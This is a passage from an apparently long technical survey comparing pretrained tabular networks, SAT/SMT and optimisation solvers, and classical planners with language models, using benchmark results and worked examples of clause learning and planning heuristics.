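Large tables often have other difficult features, so Purucker and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the effects. Only two properties significantly worsened the rank of the best pretrained network: more than 100,000 training rows and a grouped split. The network's apparent weakness on temporal data seems to reflect table size, since 57% of the temporal datasets have more than 100,000 rows, against 8% of the rest.

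In *FTFM*, Grabocka (2026) later reran the benchmark's scoring on 98 of its classification datasets. An untuned XGBoost has 1,000 points on BeyondArena's scale. CatBoost and RealMLP appear here in their tuned and blended versions.

| Classification tables | Datasets | TabPFN-3 (pretrained) | TabICLv2 (pretrained) | CatBoost (trees) | RealMLP (from scratch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000 rows | 39 | 1366 | 1333 | 1233 | 1287 |
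| 1,000 to 10,000 rows | 26 | 1408 | 1323 | 1196 | 1270 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 rows | 20 | 1201 | 1121 | 1180 | 1201 |
| over 100,000 rows | 13 | 912 | 668 | 1237 | 1285 |
| random split | 77 | 1341 | 1273 | 1202 | 1251 |
| grouped split | 11 | 1055 | 1097 | 1215 | 1279 |

The results for large and grouped tables show a weakness of networks that rely on pretraining with synthetic tables. They don't show that trees beat neural networks, since RealMLP beats CatBoost in every row. On large tables, though, RealMLP leads CatBoost by only 48 points, or about 57 wins in 100. Hundreds of thousands of labelled rows can make up for much of what a method lacks in built-in assumptions.

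Several members of the BeyondArena team work for Prior Labs, and others helped create RealMLP and TabICLv2. The finding that Prior Labs' own models lose on large and grouped tables is easier to believe because it goes against the company's interest. However, in some grouped datasets the team deleted the column that identifies the group. This helped most methods, but Prior Labs' TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better with the column left in, so its deficit on grouped data comes partly from how the team prepared the tables.

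### The claim about a million rows

In the *TabPFN-3* report of May 2026, Prior Labs says that a single pass of the model beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours, on tables of up to a million rows. But a month later, Purucker and colleagues found the same model far behind on the 22 BeyondArena datasets with more than 100,000 rows.

The two tests used different tables. Prior Labs chose 13 datasets for its own large-data test. None has more than 200 columns, and only four reach a million rows. BeyondArena's large datasets include much more difficult ones. More than a third of its tables with over 100 columns have more than 100,000 rows, as do 43% of its tables that have a column with more than 50 categories. Prior Labs acknowledges that width is a problem for TabPFN-3, which compresses each row before comparing rows. This early compression can become a bottleneck when a table is both very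 long and very wide.

The opponents also differed. Prior Labs' large-data test compared TabPFN-3 with boosted trees and TabICLv2 but not with RealMLP, the strongest method on large tables in Grabocka's figures. RealMLP's absence can't fully explain the different results, because CatBoost also leads TabPFN-3 in those figures by 325 points, or about 87 wins in 100. Tuning may have contributed, since BeyondArena tried 25 configurations and allowed up to four hours of cross-validation per run. Its trees could therefore have had far more than eight hours in total, and blending helped them further.

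The choice of tables probably matters most. TabPFN-3 also ranked first on 14 datasets with more than 100,000 rows from TALENT, a public benchmark, so the claim has some support beyond Prior Labs' own collection. The claim seems to hold for many long, fairly narrow tables, but not for large tables in general.

Prior Labs has since conceded part of the point. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, September 2026) reports that the successor model ranked first overall on BeyondArena, but that tuned networks trained from scratch still led on grouped, temporal and large data. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best older methods on grouped data. That comparison is not quite even, because Jäger and colleagues let their own models use the group identifier, which the benchmark's usual procedure removes. The improvement came from generating more synthetic tables with groups,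 many columns and many categories, changing how the network encodes each cell, and increasing the number of parameters from about 55 million to 220 million.

### The standings in autumn 2026

Pretrained networks are now well ahead on TabArena, where no table has more than about 100,000 training rows. Neuralk-AI's team reports scores from the official leaderboard of 16 November 2026, which had 109 entries from 59 models. LimiX-2 had 1,998 points, Kumo-Tabular had 1,971 and Seldon, in fourth place, had 1,904. All three are tabular foundation models, and the differences among their scores are within the margin of error.

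In September, Jäger and colleagues published a comparison that includes boosted trees and the time each method takes. For tuned methods, the fitting time includes tuning.

| Contestant | Kind | Elo | Seconds to fit 1,000 rows | Seconds to predict 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | pretrained network | 1866 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| TabFM | pretrained network | 1780 | 17 | 7.0 |
| RealMLP, tuned and blended | network from scratch | 1474 | 2,951 | 12 |
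| LightGBM, tuned and blended | boosted trees | 1404 | 417 | 2.6 |
| CatBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1382 | 1,346 | 0.04 |
| CatBoost, untuned | boosted trees | 1355 | 5.9 | 0.02 |

TabPFN-3.5 leads the best tree ensemble by 462 points, equivalent to winning about 93 times in 100. Once trained, though, trees still predict faster. Tuned CatBoost is about ten times as fast as TabPFN-3.5, which matters to a payment company that has to check every transaction as it happens. This speed comparison is rough because Jäger and colleagues ran their own timings for the pretrained networks but took the other times from TabArena.

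The size of a lead also depends heavily on which collection of datasets is used. TabPFN-3 leads tuned and blended CatBoost by 188 points on TabArena's tables with 10,000 to 100,000 rows, but by 21 points on BeyondArena's classification tables of the same size.

*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, November 2026) found much smaller differences between models. It tested 23 models on 94 public biomedical datasets, including patient records, gene activity and drug discovery. The ten models with the best average ranks were five pretrained networks, two networks trained from scratch and three tree-based methods, and no two of them differed significantly. The top five included at least one pretrained network on 88 datasets and at least one tree-based method on 57. LightGBM took 0.02 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, while TabICLv2, which had the best average rank, took 24 seconds.

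TabBioMed is recent, but it doesn't include the newest pretrained networks, such as TabPFN-3, TabFM, LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular. Another biomedical benchmark, TabBench-Bio, covers newer networks, and Neuralk-AI's team reports that Kumo-Tabular led it in November with 1,240 points, against 1,000 for an untuned random forest. However, that benchmark allows only 100 training rows per dataset, which favours pretrained networks. Biomedical tables may be harder for these networks, or TabBioMed's results may only reflect the networks available a year ago. Rerunning TabBioMed with current models would help show which explanation is right.

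### Why language models fail on tables

None of the leading networks is a language model. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested five explanations for why Claude Opus 4.6, working without tools, did so badly on small tables, changing one property of the data or the prompt at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from the other until they separate completely | Claude improved least of all the methods and stayed far behind |
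| Text hides the columns | Put the answer in one of up to 60 columns | Claude found and copied it almost perfectly |
| Long numbers confuse the model | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No effect |
| Too many rows to label at once | Ask for a half or a quarter of them per call | Average score went from 0.42 to 0.41 in both cases |
| Too many columns | Mix the columns at random into fewer or more columns | Only Claude got worse as columns were added |

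They rejected the first four. For the fifth, they multiplied each dataset by a random matrix, which replaces the original columns with any chosen number of mixtures of them. More mixtures preserve more of the original information, so a learner should do better, or at least no worse. The eight conventional methods behaved this way. Claude's accuracy fell as the number of mixtures grew, and from about 16 columns on it was no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class.

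In a second version of the experiment, Garnelo and Czarnecki expanded 20 artificial two-column problems to as many as 64 columns. The extra columns were mixtures of the original two, so they added no information. The conventional methods performed as well as before or better, but Claude's performance again fell quickly.

With two columns, Claude's answers resembled those of methods that label a point according to its nearest neighbours, and the closest match agreed with Claude on 91.6% of points. On the real datasets, none of 252 conventional models agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions, and adding random errors to those models barely increased the agreement. The experiments therefore show when Claude fails but not why. Claude's own explanations were little help, because the rule it described did not match the data in 14 of the 20 two-column problems.

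The main experiments tested only Claude Opus 4.6, and Garnelo and Czarnecki checked a second model, Qwen3-235B, only on two-column problems. The columns in random mixtures also have no meaningful names, so the models could not use headings as clues. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which makes its own tabular model. But the design is simple, and the input for all the experiments cost less than $1,000, so others can easily repeat them on newer models.

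Even if a language model could handle many columns, cost would be an obstacle. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table of 100,000 rows and 20 columns takes up about 16 million tokens, which is far more than the model can read at once and would cost about $80 per attempt.

### What closed the gap

Trees lost their lead to small networks with specialised pretraining, rather than to larger language models. TabFM has 409 million parameters, compared with 235 billion for Qwen3-235B, and the smallest Seldon model ranked seventh on TabArena with 27 million. Size does help among the specialised networks, since the Seldon model with eight times as many parameters ranked fourth. But training on more text has not so far enabled language models to combine dozens of numeric columns.

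This supports one part of the structure view. A learner's assumptions have to fit tables, and broad training didn't supply ones that do. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that people must write those assumptions into the prediction method as rules. Nobody programmed TabPFN-3 with a procedure for choosing thresholds or weighing columns. It learned its prediction method from trillions of tokens of examples, much as Sutton's argument would suggest. People designed the network's layout and the program that generates the examples, and Prior Labs changed that program when it wanted better results on grouped tables.

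A supporter of the scale view can reply that a later language model may learn the same skill without special training. Repeating the column experiment on each new generation would test this. If a model without tools or special training on numeric tables no longer lost accuracy as columns were added, general scaling would have closed this gap too.

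## Logic and optimisation solvers against language models

A pretrained network can make a good guess about tabular data from examples in a single pass, but logic problems usually need a long chain of exact steps, and one wrong step can spoil the answer. SAT solvers take around a million such steps per second. A language model working alone has to write the steps out or find a way to skip them. In tests of models up to OpenAI's GPT-5, most began to fail on formulas with about 25 variables, while solvers routinely handle thousands.

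### How a solver learns from a dead end

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. A clause is a list of conditions joined by "or", and an assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one condition true in every clause. Take five variables, *a* to *e*, and four clauses:

1. not *a*, or not *c*, or *d*
2. not *a*, or not *c*, or *e*
3. not *d*, or not *e*
4. *b* or *c*

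The solver alternates between guessing and working out what its guesses imply. If all but one of the conditions in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. This step is called unit propagation.

| Step | What happens | Values now set |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | The solver guesses that *a* is true | *a* |
| Decision 2 | It guesses that *b* is true | *a*, *b* |
| Decision 3 | It guesses that *c* is true | *a*, *b*, *c* |
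| Unit propagation | Clause 1 now requires *d*, and clause 2 requires *e* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* |
| Conflict | Clause 3 forbids *d* and *e* together | |
| Learned clause | The solver adds clause 5: not *a*, or not *c* | |
| Backjump | It drops the guesses about *c* and *b* and keeps the first | *a* |
| Unit propagation | Clause 5 makes *c* false, so clause 4 makes *b* true | *a*, not *c*, *b* |
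| Decision | It guesses *d*, and clause 3 makes *e* false | *a*, not *c*, *b*, *d*, not *e* |

The last row satisfies all the clauses. To find the learned clause, the solver starts from the broken clause 3 and traces each value back to its cause. *a* and *c* made *e* true by clause 2 and *d* true by clause 1. The conflict therefore depends only on *a* and *c*, so the learned clause rules out both being true. The guess about *b* played no part, so the solver jumps back past it. Without the new clause, the solver could reach the same contradiction again after setting *b* to false.

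A learned clause with k conditions rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible assignments. Clause 5 has two conditions, so it rules out 8 of the 32 assignments here. In a formula with 100 variables, a two-condition clause learned from a single dead end would rule out 2⁹⁸ assignments, a quarter of the total. Solvers also prioritise guesses about variables involved in recent conflicts, and they restart from time to time while keeping useful learned clauses.

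An SMT solver pairs a SAT solver with a second program that handles numbers or other data. In the earlier example, the conditions x > 3, y > 2 and x + y = 5 are replaced with true/false variables *p*, *q* and *r*. Because all three conditions must hold, the SAT solver sets all three variables to true. The arithmetic program then works out that x is at least 4 and y at least 3, which rules out a sum of 5, and returns the clause "not *p*, or not *q*, or not *r*". No assignment is left, so the problem has no solution. On harder problems the two programs repeat this exchange many times.

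Learned clauses also provide the proof when a formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose we add two clauses to the original four, "*a*" and "not *b*, or *c*". No assignment now satisfies the formula, and the proof needs only two lines. The first is "not *a*, or not *c*". A checking program confirms this line by setting both *a* and *c* to true, which would violate it, and applying unit propagation until clause 3 fails. The second line is the contradiction. Since *a* is true, the first line makes *c* false, clause 4 makes *b* true, and "not *b*, or *c*" fails.

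The checker doesn't have to search for a proof, so it can be much simpler than the solver. A user who trusts the checker can rely on a checked result without trusting the solver. The SAT Competition lets teams choose among three proof formats and supplies formally verified checkers.

### Language models on random formulas

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) gave random formulas to 12 language models, including GPT-5, OpenAI's o1, a DeepSeek reasoning model and Claude Opus 4. In the main tests, every clause had three conditions, a form called 3-SAT. They asked the models for a step-by-step method, a verdict and, for satisfiable formulas, a value for each variable.

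The difficulty of a random 3-SAT formula depends heavily on α, the ratio of clauses to variables. When α is low, there are usually many solutions and a solver soon finds one. When α is high, the solver runs into contradictions early. The search takes longest near the point where formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable, which is at an α of about 4.26 for large formulas. With 75 variables, that ratio gives about 320 clauses.

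Zhang and colleagues generated 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five clause-to-variable ratios (α) from 3.5 to 5.5, and used the solver MiniSat to find the right answers. As α rose past 4.26, the share of satisfiable formulas dropped from nearly all to nearly none, but most of the language models kept answering "satisfiable". Only GPT-5's answers followed the trend, though its share of "satisfiable" verdicts fell later and much more gradually than the true share.

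The models also had to report how many guesses and dead ends they had needed. MiniSat's guess count peaked at a ratio near 4.26, but the models' counts mostly stayed low or varied erratically. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models weren't searching as a solver does. That may be right, but these counts are poor evidence for it because the models may make them up. The length of a model's written reasoning would be a better measure of how much it searched.

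Plain accuracy is misleading on such formulas. A model that answers "satisfiable" without reading the question scores nearly 100% at a ratio of 3.5 and nearly zero at 5.5. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs. They took formulas that MiniSat had found unsatisfiable and made each one satisfiable with a small edit: reversing a condition, swapping in another variable or deleting a clause. Their measure, the accurate differentiation rate, is

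ADR = (pairs with both answers right) / (all pairs)

Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy on the pairs but an ADR of 0. Tossing a coin also gives 50%, with an ADR of about 0.25.

The tests used up to 70 pairs at each problem size. GPT-5 had an ADR of 0.79 at 25 variables. At 50 variables its ADR was 0.35, and it completed only about a fifth of the runs before the time limit. Models without extended reasoning typically scored below 0.2 at 25 variables or more. They did worse than random guessing because they rarely answered "unsatisfiable".

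These pairs are harder than ordinary random formulas. If editing one clause makes a formula satisfiable, every solution of the new formula must break the old clause, because otherwise it would also satisfy the old formula. A three-condition clause breaks only when all three conditions are false, which fixes the values of three variables, so there are probably few solutions. A low ADR therefore doesn't mean that a model would fail on a loosely constrained problem, such as a rota with plenty of spare staff.

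Zhang and colleagues also tested formulas whose clauses have two conditions, known as 2-SAT. A solver can decide these without guessing. "Not *a*, or *b*" means that *a* implies *b*, so the solver can follow chains of implications and check whether any variable both implies its own negation and is implied by it. GPT-5 stayed strong up to 50 variables, the largest size in this test, while Claude Opus 4 failed almost completely beyond 10. Apparently GPT-5 could follow implications well enough but had trouble when it also had to search. However, 2-SAT formulas also tend to be shorter, because they switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at about one clause per variable, so length may explain part of the difference.

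Zhang and colleagues also translated the 3-SAT formulas into vertex cover problems, which ask whether a given number of points in a network can touch every connection. At 25 variables, GPT-5's ADR fell from 0.79 to about 0.27. The model might have failed to recognise the same logic in a new form, but length could also have contributed to the drop. The textbook translation uses two points per variable and three per clause, so a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses becomes a network of 350 points. A longer problem leaves more room for mistakes even if the model understands the form.

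The newest model in the study was GPT-5, released in August 2025. Newer models have since caught up with classical planners, so the problem sizes at which models failed in the study are probably out of date too. Zhang and colleagues have published their formulas and scripts, so the test is easy to repeat on a current model.

### What solvers can do in 2026

Competition formulas are much larger than the ones in that study. The SAT Competition limits each line of a solver's output to 4,096 characters, which is enough to list the values of roughly 900 variables. According to its rules, most problems need several lines, so most must have more variables than that.

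SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) gives the results of the 2026 competition. SAtRes is the research group in Karlsruhe that develops Mallob.

| Track | Winner | Cores | Time limit per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | satsuma-iter+kissat | 1 | 5,000 s | 276 |
| Parallel | mallob-quick | 32 | 1,000 s | 300 |
| Cloud | mallob-quick | 800 | 200 s | 301 |

The runner-up in the parallel track solved 282 problems, and Mallob was the only qualified entrant in the cloud track. The SAT Competition had planned to use between 300 and 600 problems. If all the tracks used the same ones, at least 25 were too hard for the main-track winner within its limit. The limit per problem was 5,000 core-seconds in the main track and 160,000 in the cloud track. Mallob was therefore allowed 32 times as much computation as the main-track winner but solved only 9% more problems. Solvers do improve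 with more computation, as Sutton wants, but only slowly at this end of the range.

Some formulas remain unsolved for years. When the organisers chose the 400 main-track problems for the 2025 SAT Competition, they listed 62 as having an unknown answer.

The winning systems all use Satsuma, a tool that finds symmetries in a formula. Suppose a delivery firm has ten identical lorries. Any failed schedule has 10! = 3,628,800 versions that differ only in which lorry has which number, and a solver might waste time refuting many of them. A symmetry-breaking rule, such as numbering the lorries in order of departure, leaves only one version to refute. The solver's developers have added something close to human insight, in a form that works on any formula with such symmetries.

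SMT problems vary even more in difficulty. In SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025), the solver Yices2 solved all 3,821 problems, averaging less than half a second of processor time on each. Those problems involve equations between unspecified functions, but no statements of the form "for every x". SMT-COMP's *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025) allowed such statements, and the winner, cvc5, solved 1,714 of 4,426 problems and ran out of time on the rest. It gave no wrong answers. A user who gets no verdict from a solver knows that the question is still open, which they couldn't tell from a language model that always answers "satisfiable".

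In the 2026 SMT competition, SAtRes's entry, Bitwuzllob, won the parallel division for bit-vectors, which model fixed-width numbers inside a computer. The organisers, Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), describe in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* a program that first scrambles every problem so that no solver can recognise it by its wording. A similar precaution would suit tests of language models, since misleading names badly hurt their performance in Blocksworld.

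Theorem provers handle richer statements than SAT solvers and usually work by deriving consequences from the axioms and the negated claim until they reach a contradiction. FORSYTE, a research group that helps to develop the prover Vampire, reports in *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) that Vampire won every theorem-proving category at CASC, the main competition for such programs. The win does not establish how a frontier language model would do on the same theorems.

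### The cost of writing out the search

A rough calculation shows why a language model can't simply imitate a solver on problems of this size. The figures below are assumed round numbers.

| | SAT solver | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1,000,000 propagations per second on one core | 100 tokens per second |
| Work per propagation | one millionth of a second | 10 tokens, or a tenth of a second |
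| Price | $0.05 per core-hour | $10 per million tokens |

A solver that runs for its full 5,000 seconds makes 5 billion propagations and costs about 7 cents. The model would need 50 billion tokens to write out the same search, which would take 500 million seconds, or about 16 years, and cost $500,000. Many copies of the model could share the work and finish sooner, but the total cost would be the same.

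Even if the model produced 1,000 tokens per second and needed only one token per propagation, it would take 58 days to do what the solver does in 83 minutes. For small formulas, though, the time and cost hardly matter. A search of 1,000 propagations would take the slower model 100 seconds and cost 10 cents.

The model would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. If each step goes wrong with probability ε and nothing catches the mistakes, the chance of getting through k steps without an error is

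(1 − ε)ᵏ

A language model that averages one error per 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 100,000 correctly. If it produces an assignment, it can check the values by substituting them into the formula. But if it concludes that the formula is unsatisfiable, an early error may have ruled out the only solution, and the model would have to recheck the whole argument to find out.

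A language model may not have to search like a solver, though all of the above assumes that it does. Suppose the question is whether 21 parcels fit into 20 lockers with at most one parcel in each. Encoding this as clauses takes 420 variables, one for each pairing of parcel and locker. Plain clause learning can't use a counting argument, so the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of lockers. A model that recognises there are more parcels than lockers can answer in a sentence.

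Recognising a problem's structure is harder when the formula is just a list of numbered variables, as in a competition file. At a July workshop that SAtRes co-chaired, Fichte and colleagues presented work on using AI agents to reconstruct the original problem from a bare formula. If models become good at this, they could beat solvers on formulas with hidden structure, even though each of their steps takes far more computation. Where there is no structure to exploit, a better model will make fewer mistakes but still need more computation than the solver.

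### Finding the best route or schedule

Many practical problems require the best answer, not just a valid one. For these, a solver searches for better solutions while trying to prove a bound that no solution can beat. If the best delivery route so far is 103 km long and the solver has proved that every route is at least 100 km long, that route is at most 3% longer than the best possible. A route is optimal if its length equals the proved bound.

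MiniZinc runs a yearly challenge for such solvers, with problems in 2026 that included routing, warehouse layout and staff allocation (MiniZinc, 2026). Google's OR-Tools CP-SAT won gold in four of the five categories. CP-SAT applies clause learning to whole numbers as well as true/false values, so the idea from the small example above also works for schedules and routes. The organisers entered several other strong solvers, including the commercial programs Gurobi and CPLEX, but these weren't eligible for medals, so CP-SAT's golds don't show that it beat them. If two solvers find equally good solutions but only one proves its solution optimal, that solver scores higher.

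Researchers have also trained specialised networks for these problems, in a field called neural combinatorial optimisation. In a common design for routing, the network reads the positions of the stops and predicts which one to visit next until the route is complete. It trains on random maps by reinforcement learning. After each attempt, training changes the network's weights in the direction

(b − L) · ∇ log p(route)

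where L is the length of the route, b is a typical length for that map, and p(route) is the probability that the network gave to the route. If b is 100 km, a route of 95 km becomes more likely and one of 110 km less likely.

Once trained, the network can produce a route very quickly and work on many maps at once, which might suit a firm that needs thousands of decent routes every minute. But it doesn't provide a bound on how far a route is from the shortest possible, so the firm doesn't know whether the route is 1% or 20% too long. Training on maps with 100 stops also doesn't guarantee good routes on maps with 1,000.

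Speed comparisons can mislead here because a solver may find an excellent route in its first second and spend the next hour proving that nothing better exists. If a researcher reports that a network is thousands of times faster than the full run, most of that advantage may come from skipping the proof. McGreivy and Hakim's rule of equal accuracy or equal runtime implies that a fair comparison would use the same solver stopped after a second. A firm can combine the two methods by letting a network suggest where to look first while the solver still supplies the bound.

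### Does worst-case hardness explain the gap?

Computational complexity may not be enough to explain the language models' failures. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for every 3-SAT formula would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most theorists believe no such method exists. If they are right, no method, including a language model of any size, will be fast on all formulas.

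The same limit applies to solvers, and for plain clause learning it has been proven using formulas like the one about parcels and lockers. Worst-case hardness therefore can't explain why solvers beat language models. Solvers do well because formulas from chip designs and timetables are usually far from the worst case, and clause learning happens to suit their structure.

Arguments about what every possible method must do are also easy to get wrong. An article in *Frontiers of Computer Science* claimed to prove that SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps for n variables, for any δ between 0 and 1. The complexity theorists Allender and Williams (2025) objected in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the proof makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. It is a similar mistake to argue that language models can't solve SAT because they can't write out a solver's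 search, since the models may be able to solve it by another method.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a much more widely accepted claim about SAT, turned out to be false in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It holds that, for some δ > 0, every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) is any quantity that becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. The square root of n is an example, since it is a tenth of n when n is 100 and a hundredth when n is 10,000. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding one. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core on 16 October, and there is a version of the proof in the proof checker Lean.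 OpenAI announced a similar result from its own model on 26 October.

Neither algorithm is useful for solving formulas that arise in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that the best version of its algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The algorithm is therefore much worse than clause learning on any formula that fits into a computer's memory. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports Anthropic's estimate that its own algorithm overtakes brute force only on formulas with more than 10^10000 variables.

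The refutation matters to theorists because it removes the basis for every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis. Forecasters can no longer cite the hypothesis as a reason AI will never solve large SAT problems, but its refutation is not a reason to expect faster solvers.

According to Anthropic, Claude found the algorithm with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. At ten tokens per propagation, that many tokens would have written out 1.4 million propagations, which a SAT solver performs in less than two seconds. A language model accomplishes very little per token when it imitates a solver, but in this case Claude produced a theorem by looking for a new method.

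## Classical planners against language models

Classical planning resembles SAT solving in that the rules are complete and the best specialised programs rely on search. But language models working alone have done much better at planning than at SAT solving. On one set of 360 planning tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved only 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved 245, while the best planner solved 234. Results vary widely between kinds of task, and this variation is more informative than the totals about what each side is good at.

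### A delivery task

Suppose a lorry is in Paris, a parcel is in Lyon, and the parcel has to get to Paris. Roads connect Paris with Lyon and Paris with Lille. A planner stores the state as a list of true facts, here "lorry in Paris" and "parcel in Lyon". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the planner can use it, and effects, which add facts to the list or delete them.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
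|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from X to Y | lorry in X, road between X and Y | lorry in Y | lorry in X |
| Load at X | lorry in X, parcel in X | parcel in lorry | parcel in X |
| Unload at X | lorry in X, parcel in lorry | parcel in X | parcel in lorry |

The goal is any state that contains "parcel in Paris". One plan is to drive to Lyon, load the parcel, drive to Paris and unload it. Driving to Lille and back first would also give a valid plan, with six actions instead of four.

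A person can solve this task by hand, but the number of states grows quickly as cities and parcels are added. With ten cities and 20 parcels, the lorry can be in any of ten places and each parcel in any of eleven (a city or the lorry). That makes 10 × 11²⁰ states, or nearly 7 × 10²¹, so a planner needs a way to choose which states to explore.

### How a planner estimates the distance to the goal

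Many planners get an estimate from the action descriptions by pretending that actions never delete anything. A lorry that drives to Lyon is then in Lyon and still in Paris as well. In one version, called h_add, a fact that is already true costs 0. Any other fact p costs

h(p) = min over actions a that add p of [ 1 + Σ h(q) ]

where the sum runs over the preconditions q of action a. In the example, "lorry in Lyon" costs 1. "Parcel in lorry" costs 1 for loading plus 1 for getting the lorry to Lyon, which makes 2. "Parcel in Paris" costs 1 for unloading plus those 2, and nothing for the return journey, because the lorry supposedly never left Paris. The estimate is 3 and the true answer is 4.

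An estimate can be wrong and still point the search in the right direction. The estimate is 3 if the lorry drives to Lyon and 5 if it drives to Lille, so the planner continues from Lyon. The estimate then falls to 2, 1 and 0 over the next three actions. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) compared h_add with the length of the shortest plan on small tasks from three domains. The average rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means a perfect ordering, compared with 0.66 for the number of objects in each task.

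h_add can also be too high. With three parcels in Lyon it counts the drive to Lyon three times and gives 9, although eight actions are enough. A planner that uses h_add therefore gives up A*'s guarantee of the cheapest plan in return for speed.

LAMA, a planner by Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal, combines an estimate of this kind with landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. "Parcel in lorry" is a landmark in the example. LAMA looks for landmarks before searching and favours states with fewer left to achieve. It accepts the first plan it finds, then uses the remaining time to look for lower-cost ones. It scores states by g + w·h and gradually lowers the weight w, so that the cost already incurred counts for more.

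Satisficing planning is the search for any valid plan, and optimal planning is the search for the best one by some measure, such as the number of actions. Optimal planning can be much harder. In Blocksworld, putting all the blocks on the table and rebuilding the towers always works and takes at most four actions per block, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

### PlanBench and the case against language models

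Most of the evidence that language models couldn't plan came from PlanBench, a benchmark that Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and others introduced in 2022. According to Corrêa and colleagues, its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Models still did badly on these small tasks. Claude 3 Opus's performance collapsed when the tasks used misleading names, which persuaded the PlanBench researchers that models were recalling plans rather than working them out.

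OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote out long reasoning before answering, improved on this in 2024 but did not overturn it. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Valmeekam's later work, that the model solved only 10–12% of puzzles in Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a warehouse.

Some models now score close to the maximum on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged 97% on four PlanBench task sets, including scrambled versions of Blocksworld and a logistics domain.

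### The test with 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues used much larger tasks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and 470 passengers in Miconic, a domain about lifts. Each language model received the formal description, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the program VAL checked its plan. The planners included DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had both won tracks of the 2023 competition, and had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

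| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make sandwiches for children, some with allergies | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern with robots | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: take passengers to their floors | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
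| Rovers: collect samples and images on a planet | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to their places | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5, released four months after GPT-4.1, solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause of the last increase is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically for problems that need reasoning. If so, that change in training added more solved tasks than all the changes between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1.

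Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is too small to mean much, because with only one attempt per task, luck can shift a score by several tasks. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with ordinary ones, and it is hard to see why scrambling would help. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini, but that choice requires hindsight. Accepting a plan from either Gemini or Scorpion Maidu would have solved at least 279. The two kinds of system fail on different tasks, which matters more in practice than which one is slightly ahead.

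### Why each side wins where it does

Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns. In Spanner, the clearest case, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate and needs a new spanner for every nut. The right rule is to pick up every spanner on the way, and a model that finds this rule can solve a task of any size.

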